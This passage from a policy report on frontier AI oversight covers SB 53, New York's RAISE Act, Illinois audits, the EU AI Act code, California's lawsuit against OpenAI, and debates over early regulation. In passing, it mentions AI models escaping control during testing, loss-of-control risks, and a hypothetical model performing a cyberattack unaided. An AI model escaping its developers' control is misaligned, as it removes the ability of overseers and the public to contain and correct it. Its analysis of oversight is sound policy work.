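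The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give broader protection. It would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Both were still proposals when the paper was written on 20 August 2026.

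### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the act largely copies SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York protects whistleblowers through an existing state law. That law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it protects more people than SB 53 does.

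Illinois has gone further on outside checks. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The European Union's AI Act starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it meets the act's requirements in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Signatories agree to:

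- assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- give the EU's AI Office a safety report before selling a model in the EU;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm;
- bring in outside evaluators for most new frontier models.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. On paper, the EU therefore has all four kinds of oversight. But the act's definition leaves out models used only for research or development before release, so it may not cover an escape during early testing.

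### Subpoenas and the lack of a common standard

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face breach (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

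California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct harms or endangers the public at large (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). California still has to prove its case, but discovery could produce the internal records that have been missing so far, as it did in Minnesota's tobacco case.

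Even with those records, investigators would have no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough. Cars can be put through repeatable crash tests, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for evaluating AI were "nascent and ad hoc". SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses national and international standards, but not to meet any particular one.

This also limits the Illinois audits. METR points out that auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. A company with a lax framework could pass. In contrast, an accountant who audits a listed company applies rules that the company did not write. The EU code comes closer to a common standard because its signatories must assess the same list of risks, but each still gives its own reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable.

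### Divided companies and untested enforcement

The San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic gave technical help with SB 53 and later supported it publicly. OpenAI opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had put millions of dollars into a political group that tried to weaken New York's bill.

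This division makes a law easier to pass, because legislators no longer face a united industry. It could also let supportive companies shape the law's terms, as Philip Morris did with tobacco. One warning sign would be a company offering to accept new federal duties if the federal law overrides stricter state laws.

Enforcement of SB 53 has barely begun. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, so enforcement depends heavily on who holds that office.

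Federal officials could also block state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The main proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but negotiators could restore a provision overriding them.

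From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incident reports and whistleblower reports it has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymized, but they should give outsiders their first idea of how often people use the law.

### An employee whose test results contradict a safety report

Suppose a large developer in California claims in a published report that its new model cannot carry out a major cyberattack without human help. An employee on the testing team has results from a month earlier showing that the model did so unaided in four out of ten trials.

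The report may break SB 53's ban on false statements. The state would have to show that the error was material and concerned catastrophic risk. The company could answer that the people who wrote the report never saw the results and wrote it in good faith, so the employee's most useful evidence might be an email showing who received the results and when.

The company may have broken two other rules. SB 53 requires the report to summarise the results of the company's risk assessments. It also requires the company to follow its own framework, which might have promised extra safeguards for a model this capable. The good-faith exception does not apply to either rule. Proving that the company skipped a promised step could be easier than proving that it misled the public.

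This employee almost certainly counts as a covered employee under SB 53, so she can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She can also use the anonymous channel that the law requires large developers to provide, and the company must update her every month on what it has done. The 2016 federal law on trade secrets would also protect her if she reported confidentially to an official, since SB 53 makes it illegal for the company to issue a misleading safety report.

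The attorney general can subpoena the company's records and sue for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. SB 53 does not let the state take the model off the market, and the employee gets no bounty.

If the company fires the whistleblower, she can sue under SB 53, which uses the same test of retaliation as Sarbanes-Oxley. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. Trevor Murray had no such relief during his years of appeals against UBS.

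Federal law offers her less. No federal statute specifically bans false statements about AI safety, so the FTC would have to argue that the report deceived consumers. The FTC can demand documents. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. If the report also misled investors, she could go to the SEC, which can also demand documents. Dodd-Frank would then protect her, and she might receive a bounty. Sarbanes-Oxley would help her only if she worked at a listed company, such as Google's parent.

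Under Grassley's bill, she could report the danger itself to federal officials without having to show that anyone had deceived consumers or investors.

### Will exposure bring rules as it did before?

People who expect frontier AI to be regulated as other industries were can argue that the usual steps toward regulation are already under way. Insiders and victims have come forward, officials have issued subpoenas, and legislators have written bills. Hashim and colleagues note that politicians went from vague statements about AI to detailed bill text within a few months. On this view, the talks that stalled in September are little reason to doubt that regulation will come, since food bills failed for 27 years before one passed.

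That comparison also shows the argument's weakness, because AI regulation may not be able to wait 27 years. The argument would be stronger if Congress passed a law in 2027 addressing problems the 2026 incidents revealed, such as the lack of rules for internal testing. It would be weaker if new disclosures kept leading to hearings and letters while the bills expired.

### Must rules come before an irreversible disaster?

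Others argue that waiting for a scandal is a mistake, because some AI disasters could not be undone. Bommasani and colleagues use several historical cases to argue for acting early, though they don't endorse any particular law.

One is the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the connected computers. It spread out of his control by copying itself, and infected 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and fixing them became harder as more people depended on the network.

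Climate change is another case. A report for the American oil industry warned in 1968 that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. In Britain, the government's Stern Review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global output a year, while inaction could cost 5% to 20%.

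These cases support acting on good forecasts, but AI researchers have no forecasting tool as well tested as a climate model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing an international scientific report on AI that warns that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave it too late to reduce the risk.

The case for early rules would strengthen if escapes became harder to contain, or if models advanced several generations before a new law could take effect. It would weaken if several years of much more capable models brought only small, reversible incidents.

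### Are voluntary commitments and existing law enough?

The Trump administration argues that existing powers can deal with AI companies and that 50 different sets of state rules would hold the industry back. Supporters can cite the White House accord, under which developers agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress, and California's lawsuit, which relies on public nuisance law that is centuries older than AI. Voluntary standards are also easier to change than statutes, which matters because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model.

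But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The Midas Project's complaint is an early test of a state law that makes such promises binding. If the complaint is right, OpenAI failed to publish assessments it had promised even with that law in force.

This view would look much stronger if the accord's auditors published serious criticisms and the companies fixed the problems, or if a court used existing law to make OpenAI improve its safeguards. If a developer again kept an incident quiet until outsiders found it, that would count heavily against this view.
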